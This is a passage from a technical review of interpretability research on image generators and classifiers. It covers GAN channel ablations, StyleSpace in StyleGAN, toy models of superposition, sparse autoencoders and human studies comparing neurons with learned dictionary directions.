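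The researchers also asked people to describe the living-room channels from the images that activated them most. For 201 of the 512 channels, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of these, and most raters accepted 149 of those labels. It had no label for a channel that fires on the white bars at the top and bottom of some pictures. Raters called another channel "sofa" after seeing its top 20 images, but those images may have misled them, because over 1,000 images the channel fired mostly on ceilings.

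### Switching channels off and on

An ablation sets a group of channels to zero at some locations, which gives a changed image xₐ. An insertion instead sets them to a constant, their average activation at places where the object appears, which gives an image xᵢ. Let s(x) be 1 wherever the segmentation network finds the object and 0 elsewhere. The average causal effect of the group on the object is

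δ = E[s(xᵢ)] − E[s(xₐ)],

where E averages over random latent codes and locations. Bau and colleagues then divide by the object's usual share of the pixels, which makes rare and common objects comparable.

Suppose trees normally cover 20% of the pixels, but 50% with the channels forced on and 5% with them forced off. The effect is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45, or 2.25 after dividing by the normal coverage of 0.20. Because the score combines adding and removing, a group of channels can score well by only adding trees or only removing them.

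Objects tended to depend on more than one channel, so the researchers had to search for groups. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 channels from 512, far too many to try. They therefore gave each channel a dial α between 0 (leave it alone) and 1 (force it completely), and adjusted all the dials together to minimise

−δ + λ‖α‖,

where the second term penalises turning the dials up. They then kept the 20 channels with the highest settings. They used 20 for every object to keep the comparison equal, so this number is not an estimate of how many channels an object needs.

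### Trees, doors and chairs

In a 2020 study, Bau and colleagues took a network that generates images of churches and switched off the 20 channels that best matched trees. This reduced tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 images. The buildings remained, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. But almost half of the tree pixels also remained, so other channels must help to produce trees.

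A channel's activity can also correlate with an object without being necessary for it. In a kitchen generator, the peak activation of channel 314 predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture will contain a large window, but the generator sometimes produces large windows while this channel is inactive.

How much an ablation removes depends on the object and the scene. In conference rooms, switching off 20 channels chosen for people, curtains or windows removed most of that object. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned to treat some objects as optional and others as part of what defines the scene.

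Forcing 20 door channels on at one location can add a door to a church, with a size, style and orientation that suit the building. This works especially well where there is already a window, but it rarely produces a door in a tree or in the sky. The change had a larger effect on later layers near buildings than near trees and sky, so those layers determine whether the door channels produce a door.

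The best evidence that the choice of channels matters comes from an experiment on visible flaws in the pictures. The researchers switched off 20 channels that were active on these flaws. On pictures that activated these channels strongly, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random channels left it at 43.17. A later summary, *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), gives different values (52.87 before and 32.11 after) but shows the same pattern.

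All the object measurements rely on a segmentation network trained on real photographs. In distorted bedroom images from an older GAN, the network mislabeled some areas as "sky" and "ground". It could therefore also miss an object that an ablation had only made look odd, and the object would be counted as removed.

### One style value per channel

In StyleGAN2, you can adjust a channel without overwriting its activations. The generator turns the code w into one number per channel, called a style value, and uses it to scale that channel in the next convolution. Each channel has one style value for the whole picture, though its activations vary from place to place.

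*StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) treats these numbers as a separate latent space, called StyleSpace, or S. A generator of 1,024-by-1,024-pixel faces has 9,088 style values. Of these, 6,048 scale the channels of its feature maps, and the other 3,040 belong to layers that convert the feature maps to colours.

"StyleSpace Analysis" compared S with the input space Z and the intermediate space W using the DCI scores for disentanglement (one attribute per coordinate) and completeness (one coordinate per attribute). The researchers generated 500,000 faces and scored them with 40 classifiers trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They used the 31 attributes that were neither too rare nor too common, and for each one kept only the faces with the highest and lowest 2% of scores.

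In *Third Time's the Charm?* (2022), Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues repeated the test on StyleGAN3, the next version of the generator. Their team included all three researchers from the first study. The table gives their results for the model trained on aligned faces.

| Space | StyleGAN2 disentanglement | StyleGAN2 completeness | StyleGAN3 disentanglement | StyleGAN3 completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
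| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

S cannot contain information that W lacks, because the generator computes every style value from w. In StyleGAN2, attributes were almost equally predictable from W (0.97) and S (0.99). But the information is arranged differently in S, so single coordinates match attributes better than they do in W.

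The number of coordinates doesn't explain why S does well. S has 9,088 coordinates and W has only 512, but W+, a variant of W that gives each layer its own code, has 9,216. In a separate test on StyleGAN2, W+ scored 0.54 for disentanglement and 0.64 for completeness, while S scored 0.63 and 0.81. S scored lower here than in the first test, which used different images and more attributes, so the ranking of the spaces is more reliable than the exact scores.

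### Channels that act on one region

DCI scores measure what someone can read from a coordinate, so Wu and colleagues used another method to find out what each channel changes. They took 1,000 images and calculated how much a small change in each style channel's value would alter each part of the picture. They then compared the most affected area with regions such as hair, mouth and clothes. They counted a channel as local if the same region matched best in most images, and at least twice as often as any other region.

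In the face model, 1,871 of the 6,048 feature-map channels (31%) were local, and over half of them acted on clothes or hair. The share of local channels was lower for cars (15%) and bedrooms (8%). None of the 3,040 colour channels was local.

Most local channels are in the middle layers. *Generative Fields* (He, Henderson and Pugeault, 2025) attributes this to how much of the picture a change in each layer can affect. In a StyleGAN2 that generates 256-by-256-pixel faces, a change at one position in an early layer can affect an area of 251 by 251 pixels, almost the whole picture. In a middle layer the area is 59 by 59, roughly enough for a mouth or an eye, and in a late layer it is 11 by 11. Early layers can therefore control pose, middle layers expression, and late layers colour and texture.

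A channel that acts on only one region may still control several attributes, as a hair channel would if it changed colour and curl together. Wu and colleagues looked at the ten most local channels for each region of the face and judged that four to ten of them had a meaningful effect, depending on the region. They describe this count as subjective.

### Channels for particular attributes

To find a channel for grey hair, Wu and colleagues collected 1,000 generated faces that a classifier scored as strongly grey-haired. For each face and channel, they measured how far the style value lay from its average over all faces, in standard deviations. If these differences have mean μ and standard deviation σ across the grey-haired faces, the channel's relevance is

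θ = |μ|/σ.

A channel scores high if its style value differs from the average in much the same way in every grey-haired face. A high score shows only an association, so the researchers changed the 30 highest-ranked channels for each attribute one at a time and looked at the results.

For 16 of the 26 attributes Wu and colleagues tested, at least one channel controlled the attribute without obvious side effects. For 14 of these, the most relevant channel did so. Going by their list, ten attributes had exactly one such channel, including smiling, grey hair and gender, while glasses had four and bangs had eight. The eight bangs channels produce different hairstyles. One channel controls both black and blond hair. Some of the 16 are less clear cases. Wu and colleagues note that the earrings channel is entangled with gender, and the hats channel changes only the size of the hat.

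The search found no such channel for the other ten attributes, which include "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". Youth may be too broad for one channel, because wrinkles, glasses and grey hair each have their own. High cheekbones may lack a channel because they are correlated with smiling in the training photographs. But the search also missed some channels. The method for finding local channels found one for arched eyebrows and one for bushy eyebrows, which are both among the ten attributes.

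The researchers had also removed 14 of CelebA's 40 attributes before the search because they were too rare in the generated faces, too subjective or too neutral. So "sixteen out of 26" is not an estimate of what share of visual concepts have their own channel.

### Measuring side effects

Wu and colleagues introduced Attribute Dependency to measure how much an edit changes attributes it should leave alone. Each edit is just strong enough to change the classifier's score for the target attribute by a fixed amount. If Δlᵢ is the size of the resulting change in the score for another attribute i, and σᵢ is the usual spread of that score across generated images, then

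mean Attribute Dependency = average of Δlᵢ/σᵢ over all other attributes and images.

A second version, the maximum, uses only the attribute that changes most in each image. Suppose an edit changes three of 30 other attributes by half a standard deviation each and doesn't change the rest. Its mean dependency is only 3 × 0.5/30 = 0.05, but its maximum is 0.5.

The researchers compared single style channels with directions from GANSpace, which uses principal components, and InterFaceGAN, which fits a boundary to classifier scores. They edited gender, grey hair and lipstick in 3,000 images. For all three attributes, the style channels had the lowest mean and maximum dependency at every strength tested. The style channels also changed the person's identity least. In the examples, InterFaceGAN's grey-hair direction added wrinkles and GANSpace's made the face look older.

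The scores come from classifiers that have themselves learned correlations between attributes. The lipstick classifier could fail to detect strong lipstick on a man, and the grey-hair classifier could miss grey hair on a woman. Wu and colleagues therefore used changes in the score instead of the classifier's yes-or-no answer. This helps, but if a gender classifier has learned to associate lipstick with being female, its score will still change when only the lipstick has changed. The same classifiers scored all three methods, so the measured size of the dependency is less reliable than the ranking of the methods.

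The selection of controls is a more serious weakness. The researchers checked the style channels by eye and kept those without obvious side effects, whereas InterFaceGAN's directions come straight from a fitted boundary. All three test attributes are also among the 16 that have a good channel. The comparison therefore shows that a well-chosen channel can beat these directions, but not that channels are better in general.

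Comparing single coordinates in S with combinations of coordinates in W also changes two things at once, so the advantage could come from using one coordinate or from using S. Alaluf and colleagues obtained well-disentangled edits in StyleGAN3 from directions that combined channels in S, while their edits in W and W+ often changed the background. This suggests that the choice of space accounts for at least part of the advantage.

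### StyleSpace on later models

*LatentSwap3D* (2022) ran the DCI test on GANs that model faces in 3D. In one of them, π-GAN, S again scored clearly higher than the other spaces. The test used classifiers for the same 40 CelebA attributes, so it isn't fully independent of the earlier results.

Researchers still use single style channels as controls. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) adapts the relevance score to search for channels that open a monkey's mouth or close its eyes. In *GeoNaviDiff*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) use style channels to guide edits in a diffusion model. They consider the diffusion model better at reproducing real photographs but know of no comparable set of controls inside it. They note that many of the thousands of style channels have redundant effects, so they first group channels that change images in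 similar ways.

Some newer generators partly separate visual properties into different channels of their compressed image code. *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that one of Stable Diffusion's four channels carries only colour, while another carries most of the brightness and shape.

### Comparing generators with classifiers

In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues applied the same segmentation network, list of concepts and thresholds to a classifier and a generator. The table compares the classifier layer that had the most object channels with the generator layer that had the most object and part channels.

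| | VGG-16 classifier, 365 kinds of scene | Progressive GAN, kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Last of 13 convolutional layers | Fifth of 15 |
| Channels | 512 | 512 |
| Grid | 14 by 14 | 16 by 16 |
| Objects matched | 51 | 19 |
| Parts matched | 22 | 41 |
| Materials matched | 12 | 1 |
| Colours matched | 8 | 6 |

Concept channels are most common at the end of the classifier's convolutional layers and in the middle of the generator's. The generator runs from code to image and the classifier from image to label, so it makes more sense to compare layers by their distance from the image. The classifier's peak layer is 13 convolutional layers from the image and the generator's is 10, and their grids are almost the same size. In both networks, channels in the layers closest to the image mainly match colours, textures and materials.

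The balance between objects and parts is a fairer comparison than the total number of objects, because kitchens contain fewer kinds of object than 365 different scenes. The classifier's layer matched more than twice as many objects as parts, while the generator's matched more than twice as many parts as objects. A classifier may only need to detect an oven, while a generator has to put the door, hob and handles in the right places. The different training pictures could also contribute to this difference. Testing that would require a classifier and a generator trained on the same scenes.

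The generator's input code isn't comparable to either of these layers. It has no grid, so its coordinates don't correspond to places in the picture. In a plain GAN, the code's distribution doesn't favour single coordinates over other directions. Even after the first convolutional layer of the living-room generator, Bau and colleagues found almost no channels that matched objects. Likewise, we wouldn't expect a single pixel in a classifier's input photograph to represent a tree.

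Much of the apparent contrast between "directions in generators" and "neurons in classifiers" therefore arises because researchers searched the input codes of generators and the hidden layers of classifiers. The hidden layers of both kinds of network have channels that match concepts, and a group of channels usually does more than any single one. Classifiers also hold many concepts in directions that combine neurons, as the probes showed.

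### A channel in one space can be a direction in another

StyleGAN2 makes the contrast harder still to maintain. The style value of channel u is

s_u = a_u · w + b_u,

where a_u is a list of 512 learned weights and b_u is a constant. Reading one coordinate of S therefore means projecting w onto a direction in W. The same quantity is a single channel in one space and a direction in the other.

Moving w by a distance α along a direction n changes each style value v by α(a_v · n). To change only one style value, we would have to keep the other 9,087 fixed while adjusting only the 512 numbers in w, which is generally impossible. Editing S directly lets us change one channel without the many other changes that an edit in W causes.

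The drawback of this precision is that changing one style value usually produces a combination that no w could have produced. Wu and colleagues encountered this problem when they searched for codes that reproduce real photographs. Searching in S gave the most accurate copies but the most visible flaws after editing, while searching in W gave the least accurate copies and the most natural edits. They got better results in S by starting from a trained encoder's estimate and adjusting it only slightly.

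### Neurons that generators and classifiers share

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compares image generators with recognition networks directly, without a list of concepts. It ran generated pictures through recognition networks and correlated the activations of each recognition channel, position by position, with those of every generator channel. It kept a pair only if each channel was among the other's five closest matches. Across three GANs and five recognition networks, this typically produced about 50 shared concepts for each set of pictures and models, including heads and hands as well as contours, shading and the colour red.

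Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, repeated the comparison with diffusion generators and recognition models of up to 5 billion parameters. The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would therefore have about three to five times as many shared ones, so the proportion of neurons that are shared would fall by half or more. Untrained networks had very few shared neurons, and the number did not grow steadily with size.

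They also showed GPT-5.4, a language model that accepts images, the 20 pictures that activated each neuron most and asked whether the pictures had one visual feature in common. In larger recognition models, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" more often for shared neurons and less often for the rest. The top 20 pictures leave out a neuron's weaker activations, and Dravid and colleagues advise using these figures only to compare groups of neurons. The matches are correlations, so they are evidence that a generator and a classifier represent similar things in single neurons, but they don't show that changing such a neuron in the generator would change only that thing in the picture.

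## Are learned directions easier to interpret than neurons?

Many neurons are hard to describe simply. Oikarinen and Weng fitted weighted sums of concepts to neurons in a ResNet-50, but even these explained only about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activation. One possible reason is superposition, which makes some neurons respond to several concepts. If so, a method that finds the concepts' own directions should give people directions that are easier to understand than neurons.

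### When concepts share neurons

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in very small networks trained on artificial data. Each input x is a list of n numbers, which give the strengths of n "features" (their word for the properties a network might represent). A feature is absent, with a value of 0, with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the n features into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

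h = Wx, and x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of the matrix W, written W_i, is the direction that represents feature i in the smaller space. Training minimises the average of

Σ I_i (x_i − x'_i)²,

where the importance I_i sets how much an error on feature i costs.

Without the ReLU, this loss behaves roughly like

Σ I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ I_j (W_j · W_i)²,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum falls as more features get a direction of length one. The second grows when directions are not at right angles, because each feature then interferes with the others. In a linear network, representing an extra feature never gains more than the interference costs. The network therefore stores the m most important features at right angles and ignores the rest.

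A ReLU makes some of the interference harmless. Suppose a network stores two features in one number, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, then h = 1 and the two outputs before the ReLU are 1 and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so both outputs are correct. They are also correct if only feature 2 is present. But if both features are present at strength 1, they cancel out and the network outputs 0 for both.

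Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is present, and suppose both features are equally important. Storing both this way gives an average squared error of p²/3. Storing only one, and always guessing the average for the other, gives p/3 − p²/4. If both features are always present, storing both gives four times the error of storing one (0.333 versus 0.083). If each is present in 10% of inputs, it gives about a ninth of the error (0.003 versus 0.031). The two errors are equal when p is 4/7, or about 57%.

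Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern with five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Larger layers have far more room, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

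These networks have no privileged basis. To study neurons, the researchers added a ReLU to the compressed layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons:

| How often each feature is present | How the best network stores the features |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | One feature per neuron |
| 20% to 50% | Three features have their own neurons, and three more share the other two |
| 5% to 8% | Five polysemantic neurons represent eight features |
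| 4% or less | A pair of neurons represents each feature |

Five neurons form ten pairs, one for each of the ten features. In the last row, every neuron is polysemantic and every feature is distributed, although the layer has a privileged basis.

Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each setting and showed the one with the lowest loss. They say it is unclear how much of this behaviour carries over to real networks. Their toy model establishes that polysemantic neurons can be an efficient solution rather than a failure of training. We can't use it to work out how many neurons in an image classifier are polysemantic for this reason, because nobody has a complete list of the classifier's features or knows how often each occurs.

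Superposition also made the toy networks more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks, because an attacker can combine small interferences from many features. Elhage and colleagues suggest that networks trained to resist such attacks might therefore be easier to interpret.

### Finding directions without labels

Unlike a probe, dictionary learning needs no labelled examples. It looks for directions that can rebuild a layer's activations, and people interpret them afterwards. Let each row of a matrix A be one activation vector. The method looks for a dictionary D, whose columns are k directions called elements, and a matrix of codes Z, which gives the strength of each element in each vector. It minimises the squared reconstruction error

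‖A − ZDᵀ‖².

This error alone does not determine the directions, because changing the codes can compensate for a change in the dictionary. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) points out that many methods minimise this same error and differ only in their constraints. Principal component analysis, for example, requires the directions to be at right angles to each other.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every number in D and Z to be zero or positive. This suits activations after a ReLU, which are never negative. Because elements can add to each other but cannot cancel out, the codes tend to be sparse.

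A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes the codes with a small network, usually a single layer:

Z = σ(AW + b),

where W and b are learned and σ is a non-linear function. A TopK SAE minimises the reconstruction error while allowing at most K non-zero codes for each activation vector. Another version allows any number but adds a penalty on the size of the codes, so that it minimises

‖A − ZDᵀ‖² + λ Σ|Z|.

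The two-neuron layer from earlier, with "tree" along (1,0) and "striped" along (1,1), shows why sparsity can help. The two neurons form the dictionary {(1,0), (0,1)}, which reconstructs every picture perfectly but needs two elements for a picture with only stripes. The dictionary {(1,0), (1,1)} also reconstructs every picture perfectly and needs only one element for that picture. If pictures usually contain just one of the two concepts, sparsity favours the dictionary that matches the concepts. If trees and stripes always occurred together, it could favour a single element that combines them.

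SAEs train in batches like other neural networks, so they can handle very large sets of activations and learn many more elements than the layer has neurons. Fel and colleagues compared dictionary methods on four vision models and found that SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than NMF variants at the same sparsity.

### Splitting one neuron into several directions

In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) used a simpler method that starts from one neuron. They took the 100 images that activated the neuron most and used a clustering algorithm to group those that produced similar activations across the whole layer. After removing outliers and groups of fewer than five images, they averaged the activation vectors in each remaining group and scaled the result to length one.

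The experiment used a late layer of Inception V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. The images that most activated neuron 35 showed apples, sports and a few net-like patterns. The method found one direction for the apples and another for the sports, and discarded the nets because the group was too small. It found only one direction for neuron 16, which responds to many kinds of elliptical shape.

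The number of directions depends on a distance threshold the user chooses. Neuron 1 had a single direction for underwater scenes at one threshold, but at a stricter one it had separate directions for scuba divers and for scenes such as coral. So the method does not settle whether a neuron represents one broad concept or two narrow ones.

Eight people, three of them experts, checked directions from the first eight neurons in the layer. They always identified the image that did not belong with the others and agreed with the suggested labels 97% of the time. This suggests that the groups of images are coherent, but the sample is very small and the participants did not do the same test on the original neurons.

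### Measuring whether people understand a neuron

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test that doesn't use labels. Participants see images that strongly activate a channel and images that barely activate it, then choose which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. Random guessing is correct 50% of the time.

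In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time after seeing natural photographs for GoogLeNet channels, and 82% of the time after seeing images generated by activation maximisation. They did not do significantly better on channels that earlier researchers had picked as especially interpretable than on random ones. A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between experts and non-experts.

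*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the test to 767 units in nine models, with more than 1,900 participants. Participants scored about 80% with natural images for all nine models, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, even though larger models have more neurons and might need less superposition. With generated images, participants scored higher on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks than on an ordinary one, as one might expect from the toy model. Natural photographs were still more helpful than generated images.

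In the standard test, people choose between two photographs from the extreme ends of a neuron's activations, so a score of 80% does not mean that they understood most of the neuron's behaviour. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs for two models, starting at the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply with natural reference images and almost to chance with generated ones.

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore developed an automatic score that correlates well with the human results. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also scores properties such as clarity and polysemanticity, and compares the scores with human perception in user studies. For SAE features,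 *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a common procedure in which a language model writes a description of a feature and a prediction task tests it.

### Comparing neurons with matched dictionary elements

All these human experiments on vision models tested neurons, so they could not show whether directions are easier to understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues compared the two in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised March 2026). They recruited 481 people for three experiments and analysed the answers of the 392 who met their quality requirements.

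The researchers chose 80 neurons from a ResNet50 and 80 from a VGG16, both trained on ImageNet, and matched each neuron with one dictionary element. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used NMF to learn ten elements from the whole layer's activations on those images. They then chose the element that was most often the strongest in those images. Choosing one at random could have selected noise, and choosing the one that mattered most for the network's predictions would have favoured the dictionary, since they had not chosen the neurons that way.

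Each participant worked with either neurons or dictionary elements. After nine practice trials, they completed 40 trials, each for a different neuron or element. In each trial, they saw nine reference photographs on the right that strongly activated the neuron or element and nine on the left for contrast, then chose which of two further photographs matched the group on the right.

Like the earlier studies, the first experiment used weakly activating photographs for the contrast. This sometimes let participants choose correctly without finding any visual pattern. For example, if the left-hand photographs all showed monkeys, participants could rule out the new photograph that showed a monkey.

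The second experiment reduced this shortcut by matching the categories of the two groups. For each neuron or element, the researchers searched the 400 photographs that activated it least for ones with the same ImageNet labels as the right-hand group. If they found too few, they looked for photographs in broader categories. They could not do this for one of the 80 neurons, so they excluded it and its matching element. The third experiment used the same control with VGG16.

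| Experiment | Dictionary elements | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1: ResNet50, ordinary contrast | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| 2: ResNet50, matched categories | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| 3: VGG16, matched categories | 81.5% | 77.1% |

All three differences were statistically significant. For ResNet50, the advantage of dictionary elements was larger with the control (8.9 points) than without it (4.7 points), so the category shortcut does not explain the advantage.

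Because guessing is right half the time, these percentages may understate the difference. If participants either recognised the pattern or guessed, a score of 76.2% means they recognised it in about 52% of trials, and 85.1% means about 70%. The same calculation gives 54% for VGG16's neurons and 63% for its dictionary elements.

Dictionary elements were easier to interpret in deeper layers, with correlations between depth and accuracy of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 in ResNet50 and 0.24 in VGG16, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of dictionary elements grows with depth. The evidence for this is weaker in VGG16, where the two correlations are fairly close.

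### Does the network rely on these elements?

An element could be easy to recognise but irrelevant to the network's decisions. Colin and colleagues therefore measured the importance of each neuron and element by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the class score changes with that activation. They averaged this product over the 300 images that most activated the neuron or element, then compared each element with its matching neuron. Importance did not differ significantly in ResNet50 (p = 0.36), but the elements were slightly more important in VGG16 (p = 0.001).

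This makes it unlikely that the elements were easier to recognise only because they were less relevant to the network. But like TCAV, the check covers only small changes. The researchers did not remove the elements and measure what the network lost.

The experiments also had no group that saw the top images for random directions, which Szegedy and colleagues found can look coherent too. So we can't tell how much of the 85.1% comes from finding the right directions. The results also don't show that an element keeps the same meaning at weaker activations, where people's understanding of neurons breaks down.

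Colin and colleagues acknowledge that their control only partly removed the category shortcut. They tested just two convolutional networks, and they learned each dictionary from one neuron's top images instead of the layer's activations on all kinds of images. A dictionary for the whole layer could produce elements that are easier or harder to interpret.

### How many neurons does an element combine?

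To measure how closely an element matches a single neuron, Colin and colleagues used an index of axis-alignment. For an element d in a layer with p neurons, it is

H(d) = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂)/(√p − 1).

Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖d‖₂ is the vector's length. With four neurons, √p is 2 and the denominator is 1:

- (1,0,0,0) has a sum of 1 and a length of 1, so it scores 2 − 1 = 1.
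- (1,1,0,0) has a sum of 2 and a length of √2, so it scores 2 − 1.41 = 0.59.
- (1,1,1,1) has a sum of 4 and a length of 2, so it scores 2 − 2 = 0.

The average score was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 512 neurons, an element spread equally over about 195 neurons would score 0.40, and one spread over about 166 would score 0.45. Real elements have unequal weights, so these neuron counts are only equivalents. A random direction would score about 0.21 if we took the absolute values of its weights. The elements are therefore more aligned with neurons than random directions are, but most are far from single neurons.

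Colin and colleagues interpret ResNet50's lower score as a sign of more superposition. This is possible, but the index measures how distributed the elements are, which is not enough to show superposition.

The choice between neurons and elements also affects comparisons between networks. People found ResNet50's dictionary elements easier to interpret than VGG16's (85.1% versus 81.5%), but the two networks' neurons did not differ significantly. VGG16 had scored slightly higher on the automatic measure from 2024, which tests neurons. So a network whose neurons are hard to interpret may still have directions that people can understand.

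### Would another training run find the same directions?

If a dictionary reveals the concepts a network uses, learning it again should give roughly the same elements. Fel and colleagues tested this by training dictionaries four times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They paired the elements of two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible, then averaged the cosine similarity over the pairs, so that identical dictionaries would score 1.

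The table shows their results for DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. Reconstruction is the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary accounts for.

| Method | Stability | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.54 | 89.5% |
| SAE with a penalty on the codes | 0.71 | 83.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.93 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.93 | 89.3% |

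Fel and colleagues suggest that a stability of about 0.5 means roughly half the concepts survive a new run while the others are replaced. But the average could be the same if every element changed moderately. In either case, a researcher who names an element in one run may find no close match for it in the next.

The archetypal SAE requires each element to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with positive weights that add up to one. Using every vector would take too much computation, so the method first summarises the data with 32,000 cluster centres. The relaxed version allows small deviations from these averages. It is about as stable as the NMF variants and reconstructs activations almost as well as the TopK SAE.

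Some of this stability may come from the method's restrictions rather than the network. In the published pseudocode, the dictionary starts at a fixed set of cluster centres, so runs with the same centres have the same starting point. The dictionary's elements are also concentrated in far fewer dimensions than those of the TopK SAE, which makes two dictionaries more likely to agree. Stability is a reasonable requirement, but a method can meet it without finding the directions the network uses.

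Fel and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. The first measured how closely the dictionary's elements matched the directions that a classifier's last layer uses to recognise each class. With 32,000 elements on a ResNet, the average cosine similarity was 0.31 for the TopK SAE and 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. The second used collages of four objects to check whether a single element could detect each kind of object. On DINOv2, accuracy was 81% for the TopK SAE and 94% for the relaxed archetypal SAE. The TopK SAE's 81% is not impressive, because if all objects were equally common, always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the number of kinds.

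Another objection is that dictionary learning might find interpretable elements even in an untrained network. Similar pictures can produce similar activations before any training, so an element could group pictures that look alike without the network having learned a concept. Running the human test on an untrained copy of the network would show how much training contributes. The experiments by Borowski, Zimmermann, Colin and their colleagues all used trained networks, so they do not rule this out.

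### Are concepts directions at all?

Dictionary learning usually assumes that concepts lie along directions. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this assumption with a dictionary of 32,000 elements for DINOv2. DINOv2 divides an image into small patches and represents each as a token, a vector of 768 numbers. With at most eight elements per token, the dictionary accounted for more than 88% of the variation. Its elements had low axis-alignment scores, so most combine many neurons.

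The researchers trained linear readouts for several tasks and measured which elements each task used. The 50 most important elements for outlining objects were all active along boundaries. Estimating depth relied on shadows, converging lines and changes in texture. For many classes of object, one of the most important elements was active everywhere except on the object. It became inactive when the researchers removed the object from the picture. Network Dissection would probably label such an element as background.

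But the dictionary did not fit the usual account of superposition, in which sparse features lie along nearly perpendicular directions. Many elements were more similar to each other than this predicts, and a few elements that encode position were active almost everywhere. Fel and colleagues suggest that concepts may correspond to regions around typical examples, or archetypes. A token for a rabbit might combine a position among animals, one among colours and one among textures.

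Fel and colleagues start from attention, which transformers such as DINOv2 use to exchange information between tokens. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of several vectors, with positive weights that add up to one, so the output lies within the region those vectors enclose. The layer adds up the outputs of all its heads, so its result is a sum of points from several bounded regions. Their Minkowski Representation Hypothesis is that activations have this structure.

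If concepts are regions, moving an activation along a direction should strengthen a concept only until the activation reaches the archetype. Moving it further would produce activations that the network never normally has. This could help explain why edits made with SAE elements often stop working or reverse when they become too large.

The evidence for the hypothesis is preliminary. Straight lines between tokens left the area occupied by real activations, while paths through neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. About ten archetypes per image also reconstructed the activations at least as well as an SAE. But the dictionary that raised doubts about whether directions are nearly perpendicular came from an archetypal SAE, which tends to produce similar elements. In the 2025 comparison on DINOv2, the highest similarity between two elements was 0.97 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.73 for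 the TopK SAE. Some of the departures from the usual picture may therefore come from the dictionary rather than the model.

Fel and colleagues present the idea as a working hypothesis. One difficulty is that different sets of regions can add up to the same set of activations, so a layer's output does not determine which regions produced it. They suggest using the attention weights and each head's output to narrow down the possibilities.

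## Where do diffusion models hold a concept?

A GAN turns one code into an image in a single pass, so a concept must be in the code or in the layers that follow it. A diffusion model runs the same network at every denoising step. It might determine the pose of a head at an early step and the colour of the hair at a late one, using different activations each time. The location of a concept can therefore mean a step, a layer, a position in the picture, or the weights that all the steps share.

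Directions are hard to find in a diffusion model's starting noise, even though it seems the obvious counterpart to a GAN's code. The noise determines the whole image if the sampler adds no further randomness, but it has as many numbers as the image. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues estimated a "smile" direction by averaging the difference between smiling and unsmiling samples. This took more than 200 labelled examples in the starting noise, but only a few in one of the network's inner layers.

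### Shifting the bottleneck

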